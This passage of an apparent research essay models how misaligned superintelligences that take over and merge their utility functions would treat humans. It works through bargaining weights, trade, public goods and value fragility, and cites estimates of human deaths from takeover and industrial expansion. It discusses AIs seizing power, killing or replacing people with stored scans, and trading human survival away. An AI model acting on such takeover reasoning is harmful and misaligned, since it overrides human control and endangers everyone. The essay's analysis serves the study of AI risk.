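Halving λ halves what humans get, but the merger doesn't cause this dilution. If A kept a share λ of the resources and spent it alone, it would give humans a fraction ε of that share, which is also λε of the total. In the merger, A's concern for humans has a smaller weight but applies to a larger pool, and these two effects cancel exactly.

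This result depends mostly on the shape of the pro-human term. If the main goals are linear and only the concern for humans is logarithmic, humans get λε divided by the weight of the heavier main goal. For a λ of 0.1, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, almost the same as before.

A purely logarithmic term does not represent a small concern for humans, because a logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, which would make human extinction infinitely bad. A more realistic term would flatten out near zero. If it flattened out early enough, the successor might abandon humans completely when λ was very small, as it does in the saturating case.

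### Compared with war

The simplest assumption is that λ equals the probability that A would win if A and B fought instead of merging. If A won, it would leave Earth its sunlight, and if B won, humans would die. So even if the war itself did not harm humans, their chance of survival would be only λ.

For a saturating term, merging is therefore much better for humans than war. Merging makes their survival certain, while war would give them an even chance if λ is one half and a one in 100 chance if λ is 0.01. The exception is a fixed-weight merger with λ below one in 2,200, because the successor will certainly abandon humans, while A might have won the war. At a λ of 0.0001, humans who cared only about survival should prefer that A fight, for a one in 10,000 chance of surviving.

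In the logarithmic case, war gives humans a chance λ of getting ε of everything, while the merger gives them λε of everything for certain, which is the same amount on average. Tomasik makes the same comparison for his two ideologies. With equal chances of winning, each expects a value of 50 from fighting, but a careful compromise could give each 60 for certain, because each side loses the least value on its first concessions.

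An agent with increasing returns would prefer an even chance of all matter to a guaranteed half. Tomasik's example is an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter gives this agent a quarter of the greatest possible value, while the gamble gives it half on average. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, and a concern only for human safety is very different from this agent's values.

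The comparison also depends on what would happen without the merger. If A would otherwise have had no rival, humans would have been safe, and the merger can at best keep them safe. If the alternative was war, the merger helps them, probably by more than calculated here, since a war between superintelligences could kill humans even if A won.

### A planet or a galaxy

Earth's sunlight might keep humans alive and well, but it would leave them with almost none of the future. In a 2010 online discussion of how much this matters, one participant claimed that even a small error in an AI's values would cause humanity an astronomical loss. Another replied that this assumes the value humans get from resources keeps growing in proportion to them, and asked whether having all of the reachable universe is a hundred times better than having one percent of it. If a moderate weight on human preferences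 is enough to achieve most of what humans value, a misaligned AI that gives them that weight is much less bad.

The same participant suggested comparing what humans would gain by going from a future without AI to a small share of the universe, with what they would gain by going from a small share to a large one. If the first gain is much bigger, a small weight gives humans most of what they could want.

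The reply is that a small protected habitat gives up nearly everything humanity could have had. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts that life on a small allotment could be excellent, since a superintelligence that had decided to keep humans around would have no reason to do it badly. But a given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so humans could never grow to match the AIs in charge. As resources ran out in the very distant future, their small allotment would also limit how long they and their civilization could last. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a companion essay to *Convergence and Compromise*, argues that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of outcomes. If that is right, a future will probably miss most of that value unless somebody deliberately aims for it.

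Forethought also gives the best example of a small share being enough. Suppose most people would be happy with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and both would get a future close to the best they could imagine. The Milky Way is one of about four billion reachable galaxies, so a very small share is enough if one galaxy can fully satisfy human values.

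Even if the value humans get from resources has no upper limit, a small share might be worth most of the total. Suppose that humans value resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. If every star gives off about as much light as the Sun, the output of the reachable universe is about 34 tenfold increases above that. All of Earth's sunlight is only four tenfold increases above current use, so a successor that leaves humans only that sunlight gives them about an eighth of the possible gain. A successor with a logarithmic concern and a λ of 0.1 would give humans a ten-millionth of all resources. If that means a ten-millionth of the reachable universe, humans would get 400 galaxies, or 27 of the 34 tenfold increases.

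Both sides in the 2010 discussion could therefore be right, but about different successors. The terrarium is the likely result if A's concern is satisfied once existing humans are safe, and increasing λ would not get them more. If A's concern extends further, even a very small weight could give humans most of what they want.

### What this depends on

The margin of 2,200 assumes that A's concern takes few resources to satisfy. Humans can fare worse under a more ambitious concern. Suppose that A's pro-human term rises linearly with the resources humans get and reaches its limit only when they have a hundred-thousandth of all resources. A unit spent on humans would then be worth a tenth as much to A as a unit spent on its main goal, so A would give them nothing even without a rival. A would help only if the first part of its concern, keeping people alive, counted for much more than the rest.

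The AI must also care about treating humans as they would want to be treated. The 2010 discussion distinguished two ways an AI's values can differ from human ones. A merger lowers the weight on a preference, while an error in training can produce a different preference, which may give the original no weight at all. In the second case, a high λ would only help the successor pursue the wrong thing.

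Finally, the successor has to act on a term this small. Greenblatt notes that people and human organizations almost never do a good job of satisfying tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. An AI might understand that it wants to keep humans alive and never get around to it, although he thinks this is unlikely for AIs running a huge industrial expansion. He originally put the chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at about 85 percent, including cases where somebody else paid them to do it. In a later comment, he put the chance that they would care enough about this for its own sake to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on it at about 35 percent. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take more than four times that share, so the chance that an AI like A would leave a gap in its Dyson sphere is presumably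 lower still.

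## When humans are given up as a concession

The successor might let humans die because its utility function gives them too little weight to justify the resources needed to spare them. A could also agree to their deaths during the negotiations, in return for something it wants more. It could do this while still caring about humans, just as people sell things they are fond of when the price is high enough.

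### The price of a concession

Agents with different goals can gain from trade because each can give up what it values relatively less than the other does. In one of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maximizer needs planets for their iron and carbon, while a rival that wants to run simulations of happy minds needs stars for their energy. If each starts with some of both, they both gain when the maximizer trades its stars for the rival's planets. Earth could be part of such an exchange. A would give up human welfare in return for more resources for its main goal, and humans would get none of those resources.

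If both main goals are linear, we can work out the lowest price A would accept. Let A's main goal be worth 1 when it has all the resources there are. An extra fraction g of all resources is then worth (1 − ε)g to A, and keeping humans safe is worth ε. A will give humans up if

(1 − ε)g > ε

so it wants slightly more than a millionth of all resources. B will pay at most what it gains, which is the resources that sparing humans would have used up. If we call this fraction k, the two AIs can agree on a price only if k is larger than about ε. If sparing humans costs nothing but the sunlight that reaches Earth, A's price is about 2,200 times what B would pay, so A keeps the humans.

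### Who holds Earth first

Which AI controls Earth when the bargaining starts may not matter much, for a reason the economist Ronald Coase explained in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In his example, a cattle-raiser's herd strays onto a farmer's land, and the third steer destroys an extra $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping that steer costs them $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer the cattle-raiser up to $3 to get rid of the steer, so keeping it still costs them $3 in lost income. Either way, they keep the steer only if it earns them more than $3 on top of its other costs, so the law affects who gets the money but not the size of the herd.

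The same reasoning applies to Earth. If k is smaller than ε, A will keep Earth if it already owns it and buy it from B if it doesn't. If k is larger than ε, B will keep Earth or buy it from A. Earth goes to whichever use an AI values most, and who owns it at the start only affects who pays whom. Like the crops, humans have no part in the bargain that decides their fate.

Coase's result assumes that bargaining costs nothing. He pointed out that it is often very expensive, and that a firm can avoid the expense by acquiring everybody's rights and deciding how to use them. A merged successor would likewise hold all the rights, so it would have no reason to consider which parent used to own Earth, and would use it for whatever adds most to the merged function.

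The result also assumes that the amount of resources each side thinks humans are worth doesn't depend on how much it owns. This is true for linear goals but not for logarithmic ones. A logarithmic main goal gains the same amount from a one-millionth increase in resources however much A already has. If A owns everything, it will give up humans for a millionth of everything. If it owns a twentieth, it will give them up for a millionth of that twentieth, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the total. Owning Earth adds almost nothing to A's resources, so who holds Earth first still hardly matters. A's overall share does matter, because A will give up humans for less when it owns less.

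An A with a logarithmic main goal therefore cares about humans in the way Greenblatt has in mind when he writes of slight caring.

### What sparing humans costs

Sparing humans would take few resources, but that doesn't mean any AI will do it. Yudkowsky makes this point with the example of Arnault and the $77 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that.

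Yudkowsky also argues that humans could not pay for the sunlight themselves. Even if Arnault wants an Oreo cookie, nobody can sell him one for $77, because he can buy it for less elsewhere. The law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that trade would protect humans, though people often cite it as a reason to expect this. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that the weaker country survives. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the stronger country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45, with both still getting the same hot dogs and buns. The law doesn't show that humans could produce more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could, so humans might lose the sunlight, just as people stopped feeding many of their horses once they had cars.

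If Yudkowsky is right about this, any resources for humans in the running example have to come from A's share. A commenter under his essay thought that Arnault would probably spend $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Another replied with a speech by a future AI, GPT-100, which asks why it should give humans an Earth when GPT-99 and GPT-98 will each want one too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks humans have a special claim on an AI that doesn't care about them. But A does care about them, so the important question is how much A would have to give up for them.

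In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argues that keeping humans alive would mainly delay the AIs. They could expand their industry at full speed until they were able to build shelters, stop while they moved people into them, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Leaving Earth intact and doing more of the building in space might delay them by up to three years, though probably by less than one. Once the expansion was well under way, even giving humans a whole star would use less than one part in 10²⁰ of all resources.

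Delay loses resources because the expansion of the universe keeps moving galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that the loss is about one part in five billion a year. This loss, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, is less than half the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. If four billion galaxies are reachable, a year's delay loses a little under one of them.

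Christiano made similar estimates in his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He put the gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, and guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by about a month. He thought that Soares and Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would develop implied a delay of only hours or days.

Impatient AIs lose much more by sparing humans. An AI that discounts the future by 1 percent a year loses nearly a thousandth of everything it values if it waits a month, which is over 800 times ε. If A were this impatient, it would give humans up without any merger. But humans would also be in danger if only B were impatient. Suppose that both AIs have linear goals and equal shares. To avoid a month's delay, B would give A up to about one 2,400th of all resources, and A would agree for a millionth. The trade would then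 kill humans whom A would have protected on its own.

The takeover itself could also make it harder to spare humans, because some ways of seizing power kill many people and a weak AI may not be able to use the alternatives. For an AI with a linear goal, a one-in-a-million fall in its chance of success is as bad as losing a millionth of its resources, so A would not accept a larger risk than that to keep humans alive. Soares points out that surviving humans might build another superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them forever. Christiano thinks this matters only for weak AIs, because a moderately advanced civilization could make the danger from humans negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

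Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. He attributed about 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial expansion, 5 to deaths during the takeover, and 4 to AIs that actively want humans dead. A tiny concern for humans would prevent many of the deaths from industrial expansion but few of the others. He later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25 percent to 35 percent.

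These figures are rough guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, but the pattern seems right. Over the long run, keeping humans alive takes almost none of the AIs' resources, so if the AIs kill them, it will probably be early on, when speed and safety from attack matter most. If A and B merge before they have power over humans, they will therefore decide what to do with humans when sparing them requires the largest sacrifice.

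### Losses the merger causes

Suppose sparing Earth means giving up a fraction k = 10⁻⁷ of all resources. At Ord's rate, that loss would equal a delay of 500 years, far longer than anyone expects. For AIs that discount the future by about one part in a million a year, it could equal a delay of one month. Both main goals are logarithmic, and A's pro-human term is 1 if the successor spares humans and 0 otherwise.

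Reducing all resources by a fraction k reduces the logarithm of each share by about k. The weights of the two main goals add up to almost one, so sparing humans costs the merged function about k in total. It also adds λε. The successor therefore spares humans if

λε > k

With no rival, A would spare humans, because ε (10⁻⁶) is larger than k (10⁻⁷). If A merges with a λ of 0.05, the successor's weight on human welfare is λε = 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is smaller than k, so the successor gives humans up. The break-even λ is k/ε = 0.1.

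This decision leaves A worse off unless B has already compensated it. A's main goal gains a ten-millionth, but A loses the humans, who are worth a millionth to it. If A foresees this, it will ask for a higher weight, and raising λ from 0.05 to 0.050000045 is enough to make up the loss. B then gives up 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ of all resources, but its share of what the successor saves by not sparing Earth is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. Both AIs end up better off than if the successor had spared Earth.

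Whether the merger is to blame depends on what would have happened without it. If A would have had no rival, humans would have survived without the merger. If A and B would have fought, the merger took away the 5 percent chance that A would win and spare humans, assuming humans survived the war. If A would have kept a twentieth of all resources and spent it separately, the merger made no difference, because sparing Earth would have taken two millionths of A's share and A would give up only one millionth for humans.

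Now let k be 10⁻⁵. Humans die after the merger, but A would not have spared them even with no rival, because they are worth only a tenth of k to it.

The merger leaves humans worse off than they would be under an A with no rival only if k lies between λε and ε, which is between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ for a λ of 0.05. If k is smaller, the successor spares them, and if it is larger, A would have given them up even without the merger. The loss from a year's delay is 250 times smaller than the bottom of this range, so a successor that was patient and already secure would spare humans even if A were a weak partner.

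### A partner that wants humans gone

B has had no opinion about humans so far, but it might want something that their survival would prevent. Christiano mentions AIs that want to turn Earth in particular into a giant datacenter, or that simply don't like humans very much. Let δ (delta) be the weight that B gives to such a preference. In the merged function, the net weight on human survival is

λε − (1 − λ)δ

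If the net weight on humans is negative, the successor will get rid of them even if sparing them takes nothing away from its other goals. If A and B are equally strong, the sign depends only on whether ε is larger than δ. If λ is 0.05, B has 19 times A's weight, so a δ of 5.3 × 10⁻⁸, about a nineteenth of A's concern, is enough to make the net weight negative.

Humans need very few resources, which helps them when the successor weighs A's concern against the value of those resources. This cannot protect them here, because the successor weighs A's concern against B's dislike, and the resources hardly matter. Christiano made this point about a single AI, arguing that even tiny preferences for or against humans would count for more than the resources gained by killing them.

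A positive net weight may also be too small to protect humans. Suppose that A and B are equally strong, B's dislike of humans (δ) is 9 × 10⁻⁷, and sparing humans requires a sacrifice of 10⁻⁷. Without B's dislike, humans would have a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and would be safe, but the dislike reduces their net weight to 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the successor gives them up.

The formula applies only if A and B cannot both get what they want. If B wants a datacenter on Earth, the successor can move humans somewhere else, and Greenblatt notes that keeping people alive is cheap even for an AI that destroys the planet. If B wants no humans to exist anywhere, there is no room for compromise on their survival. (B might also exaggerate its dislike to get a better deal, or threaten to harm humans.)

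Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want humans dead. Humans feature heavily in training, so an AI might end up with strange preferences about them, but he expects it would probably prefer something less specific on reflection. A commenter under his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* asked why an AI that acts on tiny motives should act only on the good ones. Such an AI might have equally small wishes to make Earth as law-abiding as possible, or to fill it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. These wishes are a serious problem for a merger, because the successor inherits them from both A and B.

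### Cheaper substitutes

So far, the successor has chosen between sparing Earth and letting everyone die. But there may be several ways to satisfy A's concern, and the successor will look for the one that uses the fewest resources. The table gives four options with invented figures for resource use and value. The last column shows the range of λ for which the successor would choose each one, if ε is one millionth and both main goals are logarithmic.

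| Option | Cost (fraction of all resources) | Value to A (Earth = 1) | Chosen if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Earth as it is | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | above 0.9 |
| Keep people in shelters or a small reserve | 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 | 0.023 to 0.9 |
| Run people as uploads | 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 | 0.0023 to 0.023 |
| Store scans of their brains | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.0023 |

The successor multiplies each option's value by λε, subtracts the cost, and picks the option with the highest result. If λ is 0.05, it gives humans up when sparing Earth is the only way to keep them, but keeps them in shelters if it can. If λ is one half, it would spare Earth if that were the only option, but it still chooses shelters when they are available because they are nearly as good and cost a tenth as much. Substitutes can therefore save humans when A is weak, but they can also lead the successor to take Earth when A is strong enough that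 it would otherwise have been spared.

The real difference in resources may be smaller than this. Greenblatt thinks uploading people would take anywhere from a thousandth of the resources needed to keep them physically alive to just as many. In either case, the AIs would lose the most from the delay while they round people up, which is similar whether they scan people or put them in shelters. A commenter found this hard to believe, since the AIs could store the scans and never run them. Greenblatt agreed that never running them would amount to death, but he expects the AIs to run some of the uploads if they have any motive at all, because doing so would take so few resources.

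In the running example, A's term refers to welfare that humans would recognize as their own, so an option that nobody would want is worth little to A. But A and B have to write this term into the merged function, and B gains from a looser definition that the successor can satisfy with fewer resources. A can therefore make a concession while keeping the term. For example, it can agree to let "humans" include scans if B offers more in return than the difference is worth to A.

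Substitutes can satisfy some preferences even without bargaining. One of Greenblatt's commenters pointed out that a plush toy can satisfy a person's wish for a pet. In the speech under Yudkowsky's essay, GPT-100 says that simulated humans would serve its research as well as real ones, and that it would reset them to 1999, before they knew about advanced AI. Tomasik suggests that some deep ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals, which would also please animal welfarists. That may be a good deal for both groups, but it leaves fewer wild animals alive. If A's concern for humans is similar, an arrangement that leaves no living humans can satisfy both A and B.

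Someone outside the merger might also offer the AIs something in exchange for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt includes aliens that the AIs might meet, as well as parties that never communicate with them but cooperate because each can predict what the other will do (acausal trade). He estimated about a 75 percent chance that such trade would give AIs enough reason to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He estimated a 35 percent chance that AIs would care that much about keeping humans alive for its own sake.

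An outside buyer's offer would not shrink with λ. If a buyer offered the successor more resources than sparing humans would take, the successor would accept even if A's weight were zero. But the buyer would decide what condition it wanted the humans in. One commenter thought some buyers might prefer humans in perfect stasis to humans who had lived for millions of years in poor conditions. Stored scans would suit the widest range of buyers, since the successor could rebuild people from them later. A successor unsure which buyers might appear could therefore scan everyone, store the scans, and wait for an offer.

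## When several AI systems each care a little

In the running example, A is the only AI that cares about humans. But developers train their systems on much of the same human writing, so if one AI picks up a small concern for humans, others might too. A merger among several such AIs would combine these concerns along with everything else the AIs want.

### The weights average

Suppose there are many AIs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. AI number i has a weight of λᵢ in the merged function and gives human welfare a weight of εᵢ in its own function. To find the weight of human welfare in the merged function, we multiply each AI's concern by its bargaining weight and add up the results:

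λ₁ε₁ + λ₂ε₂ + λ₃ε₃ + …

The λs add up to 1, so the merged system's concern for humans is an average of the individual AIs' concerns, with stronger AIs counting for more. It can't be lower than the smallest of those concerns or higher than the largest.

If a hundred equally strong AIs each give human welfare a weight of one millionth, the merged function also gives it one millionth. If only one of the hundred cares, the weight is 10⁻⁸. The number of parties makes no difference to the average, which depends on how much of the bargaining power belongs to AIs that care. (An AI that wants humans gone has a negative ε and pulls the average down.)

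Human welfare has a weight of one millionth whether A acts alone or the hundred caring AIs merge. When A acts alone, its main goal has 999,999 times as much weight as human welfare. In the merger, a hundred main goals split that weight, so each has only about 10,000 times as much as human welfare. Whether this helps humans depends on the shape of the main goals' utility functions. The table gives the largest fraction of all resources that each arrangement would give up to spare humans, assuming every AI that cares has an ε of one millionth and the main goals all differ.

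| Arrangement | Linear main goals | Logarithmic main goals |
|---|---|---|
| One AI that cares owns everything | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 equal AIs, all caring, each deciding alone | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 equal AIs merge, one of them caring | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 equal AIs merge, all caring | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

With linear main goals, a unit of resources adds only a hundredth to the merged function, because only one of the hundred AIs wants whatever the successor makes with it. Human survival adds a millionth, because all of them want it, so the successor will give up as much as a ten-thousandth of all resources to spare humans. With logarithmic main goals, sparing humans reduces what every AI gets, so the successor will give up only a millionth of all resources, the same as one AI that owns everything. Each of the hundred AIs acting alone would give up only a millionth of its own hundredth. In both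 cases, a merger of AIs that all care about humans accepts a sacrifice a hundred times larger than any of them would make alone.

The advantage over a single owner in the linear column depends on the AIs having different main goals. If all hundred AIs want paperclips, paperclips have nearly all the weight in the merged function, and the successor will give up only a millionth. Humans would therefore do no better with a hundred copies of one AI than with one AI, but they would do better with a hundred AIs whose goals are unrelated, provided those AIs share the concern for humans.

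### A good that nobody buys alone

Human survival is a public good among the AIs that care about it. If one of them keeps humans alive, the others get what they wanted too, whether or not they contributed. Paul Samuelson's rule for how much of a public good to provide, known as the Samuelson condition, is to keep adding to the good until the benefit of the last unit, summed over everyone who values it, equals the cost of that unit. If the good comes in one piece, as human survival roughly does, the rule is to provide it when the summed benefits exceed the cost.

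Suppose a hundred AIs each value human survival at 1, and keeping humans alive takes resources worth 20. No AI will give up 20 to get 1, so if they act separately, humans die. A successor that gives all hundred equal weight compares a total benefit of 100 with the 20 it would give up, and keeps humans alive. If only 15 of the AIs cared, the total benefit would be 15 and the successor would let humans die.

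The AIs also need to agree on how to divide the loss of 20. A successor with linear goals has no preference about the division, but an AI whose main goal took the whole loss would be worse off than if humans had died. If they divide it equally, each loses 0.2 and has a net gain of 0.8. Without a merger, even an equal split is unstable, because an AI that expects the other 99 to contribute can contribute nothing and still get the full benefit of 1.

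The idea is an old one in discussions of charity. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so no noble gives anything away. If all the nobles are taxed, however, the peasants get $1,000 for every dollar that one noble pays, and the nobles favour raising the tax until the two groups have about the same total income.

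The nobles care far more about peasants than A cares about humans, but the kingdom example shows that we can't tell how much an agent cares just by watching what it does alone. An AI that would let humans die if it had to use only its own resources to save them might still vote to save them if a hundred others contributed too.

Dai doubted that the idea explains much about real charity. In the comments under Christiano's post, Dai asked why, if people wanted a world without poverty, countries put so little effort into coordinating on foreign aid when they coordinate on pollution and weapons. Another reader pointed to the international target of giving 0.7 percent of national income. Dai replied that aid from rich countries had fallen as a share of their income since 1960, and that the agreements seemed to have had no effect. Christiano agreed that Americans don't want to spend very much on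 aid, but said that international agreements are generally weak, so the lack of one for aid is not much evidence. Whoever is right about aid, a shared concern leads to no spending until somebody can make everyone contribute, which a merged successor can do because it already holds all the resources.

### How far sharing can go

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which develops an idea of the researcher Tom Davidson, applies the same reasoning to people living after superintelligence. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, such as happy civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilizations, so if they act separately, they all make copies. If they all agree to make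 happy civilizations, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain.

A second example in the essay has ten billion people and $100 trillion. Each person has a personal need that is soon satisfied, a linear wish for copies of themselves, and a shared wish that is also linear but five billion times weaker. A dictator with all the money would spend $400 on their own needs, the rest on copies, and nothing on the shared wish. People acting separately would also spend nothing on it. If they coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the shared wish, because for each dollar a person gives up, the group spends ten billion dollars on something that person values.

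A merger can do the same for human welfare, but only if enough AIs take part. Suppose the pro-human terms are linear, so that each AI wants as many happy humans as possible. A alone would devote no resources to this, and neither would a hundred merged AIs, since each main goal would still have 10,000 times the weight of human welfare. The successor would devote resources to humans only if about a million equally strong AIs merged, all with different main goals and the same concern for humans. Beyond that threshold, it would devote everything to them. A million independent superintelligences seems unlikely. The more realistic benefit is that the successor would accept a delay or detour for the sake of humans that no single AI would accept.

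Human welfare also has to be what the AIs have in common. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to their own nation a hundred times as much as benefits that everyone wants. If a billion of the world's ten billion people belong to the nation, the nationalist does ten times better by joining with them than with everybody. AIs might likewise share a much stronger interest in something other than humans. If that interest has no limit, it competes with human welfare as a shared main goal would, and it reduces how much the successor will give up to spare humans.

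Spreading power among more agents can also reduce the resources that go to a shared concern. If each agent's main goal saturates, a single agent holding all the power satisfies one main goal and has nearly all its resources left for the shared concern, while the merged successor of a hundred AIs may have to satisfy a hundred main goals first.

Coordination makes no difference if agents spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods whatever the price. Forethought thinks people today behave roughly this way, since they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is very effective. But as noted in the essay, this pattern fits someone who values their own spending on a cause, and such spending isn't really a public good. The distinction matters for AIs. If a hundred equal AIs care logarithmically about how many resources humans end up with, they will give humans only about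 10⁻⁸ of all resources when they act separately, since each relies on the others to give. Their merged successor would give humans 10⁻⁶. If each AI instead cares about its own contribution, the total is 10⁻⁶ with or without a merger.

### Paying without a merger

AIs that don't want to merge could sign a contract instead. Forethought studied contracts in which each signer pays $1 towards the shared good, but only if at least 90 percent of people sign. If a thousand people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1 percent of a dollar spent on themselves, each signs with about 89.5 percent probability, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time. With a hundred million people and a value of 0.001 percent, it takes effect about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signer would get $900 of value for $1. A contract that required every signature would remove the temptation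 to stay out, but one mistaken or stubborn person could block it.

Superintelligences might be predictable enough to make the unanimous contract work. But Forethought argues that an agent that expects somebody to propose such a deal can gain by changing itself so that it no longer cares about the good, because nobody will then ask it to pay. If everyone who cares does this, the good gets no money. The proposer could promise in advance to include everybody who ever cared, but then the outcome depends on who commits first. AIs that can rewrite their utility functions could presumably delete a concern, which people can't easily do.

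For these reasons, Forethought currently favours a government that can tax people to pay for what they vote for. A merged successor is an extreme version of such a government, because once it exists, no separate agent can keep its money and let others pay. AIs that have not yet joined still face the problem, since each may hope that the others will merge and protect humans without its help.

Agents that can't communicate might still act on a shared sum of values. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts with a game in which 20 people each choose between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Each player gets more by taking the $5, whatever the others do. But each gets $38 if all 20 give and only $5 if all 20 take. If the players know that they reason in very similar ways, a player who gives has good evidence that the others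 will too. Oesterheld argues that this justifies giving, even though nobody's choice affects anyone else's.

He extends this to civilizations so far apart that they will never interact. If the universe is large enough, some distant agents will reason much as we do while wanting different things. He proposes that all of them should maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give each agent the same gain from the arrangement. An agent should even help others who could never help it, because its choice is evidence of how agents that can help it will choose.

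An AI that accepted this reasoning could have a motive to care for humans even if neither it nor any partner had an ε above zero. The motive would be stronger if many distant agents cared about beings like humans, and Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about what they value. Forethought finds the idea promising because it prevents free-riding. If an agent keeps its resources for itself, that is evidence that all similar agents will do the same. The idea also works for a single dictator, who would otherwise have nobody to pool resources with. But it requires a theory of rational choice that many people reject, and the distant agents might prefer happy minds of some other kind to the humans on Earth.

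### When each AI has part of it

In a 2011 online exchange, Dai and a commenter called Perplexed discussed AIs that care about different things, unlike the ones considered so far. Perplexed suggested that several AIs with imperfect versions of human values could reach an acceptable outcome by bargaining. Dai replied with an example in which a good future has to be both happy and varied. By human standards, a happy and varied future scores 100, a happy but monotonous one scores 10, and an unhappy one scores 0 whether or not it is varied.

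Alice builds an AI that cares only about happiness, and Bob builds one that cares only about variety. If the two AIs merge their utility functions with equal weights, the result is the average of the two functions.

| Future | Human values | Merged AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and varied | 100 | 100 |
| Happy and monotonous | 10 | 50 |
| Unhappy and varied | 0 | 50 |
| Unhappy and monotonous | 0 | 0 |

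Dai saw the two scores of 50 as the problem because the merged AIs would treat an almost worthless future as half as good as the best one. Perplexed agreed that they were not ideal but pointed out that the best future still scored highest, and that a 50-point penalty should be enough to steer the successor away from the bad ones. Perplexed saw the alternative as a single AI built by either Alice or Bob, which would certainly leave out something essential.

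Both points are correct, and the size of the penalty matters only when the best future is harder to achieve. If the successor creates many lives and adds up their scores, it will choose monotonous happy lives whenever it can make more than two of them with the resources one varied life takes. On Dai's numbers, that exchange would be worthwhile under human values only if the successor could make more than ten monotonous lives for each varied one. The successor would also choose a guaranteed monotonous future over a 49 percent chance of the best one.

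The AIs in the running example would have more reason to economize, because they want other things much more. Suppose there are a hundred of them with logarithmic main goals. Fifty care a millionth about happy humans, and the other fifty care a millionth about varied human lives. Moving from a monotonous future to a varied one adds half a millionth to the merged function, so the successor will make that change if it takes less than half a millionth of all resources. That is about 1,100 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. So partial concerns can be good enough if human welfare takes few resources.

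Perplexed then gave an example with five AIs, in which a good future needs happiness, excitement, social interaction and meaningfulness. One AI has all four requirements, and each of the others leaves out a different one. Each AI gives 100 to a future that meets all its requirements and 0 to any other. If the five merge with equal weights, a future with all four scores 100. A future that lacks one scores 20, because only the AI that leaves out that requirement gives it 100. Any other future scores 0. The merged utility function is much closer to human values than the one in the first example, and Perplexed concluded that bargaining tends to preserve the requirement that nothing essential be missing.

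The accurate AI has surprisingly little effect in this example. Without it, a future with all four requirements would still score 100, and a future with only three would score 25. The result depends mostly on the other four AIs making different mistakes, so that three of them still require whatever the fourth has forgotten. If all four had forgotten meaningfulness, a future without it would score 80 with the accurate AI in the merger and 100 without that AI. AIs that learn from similar data might well make the same mistake.

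Both examples also assume that an AI that has forgotten a value is indifferent to it. None of the AIs wants monotony, so Alice's AI loses nothing when Bob's gets the variety it wants. *On the fragility of values* describes a toy model in which this indifference lets a small weight have a large effect. In the model, a good life has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and the value of a future is the level of its lowest component. An AI whose utility function leaves out autonomy will produce a terrible world. The essay argues that values are fragile in this way when people write them down, but reasonably robust once they are in a utility function.

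We can test that claim with a merger. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and one unit raises one component by one level. The faulty AI would put about 1.01 units into each of 99 components and none into autonomy. The accurate AI would put one unit into each of the 100 components. If they merge, moving a unit to autonomy raises the accurate AI's utility by 1 and lowers the faulty AI's by only 1/99, so the merged AI provides full autonomy if the accurate AI's weight is above 1 percent and none if it is below.

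### Many AIs that are all slightly wrong

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines the more pessimistic view that value fragility still holds when there are many powerful agents and none of them has exactly your values. Value fragility is the claim that two slightly different sets of values lead to very different futures when powerful agents pursue them to the extreme. One argument for this view is that agents able to make credible commitments would merge and act as a single agent, whose values would also differ slightly from yours. Another is that the agents would divide up the universe, and if one AI makes paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, the result is no better for humans than paperclips alone.

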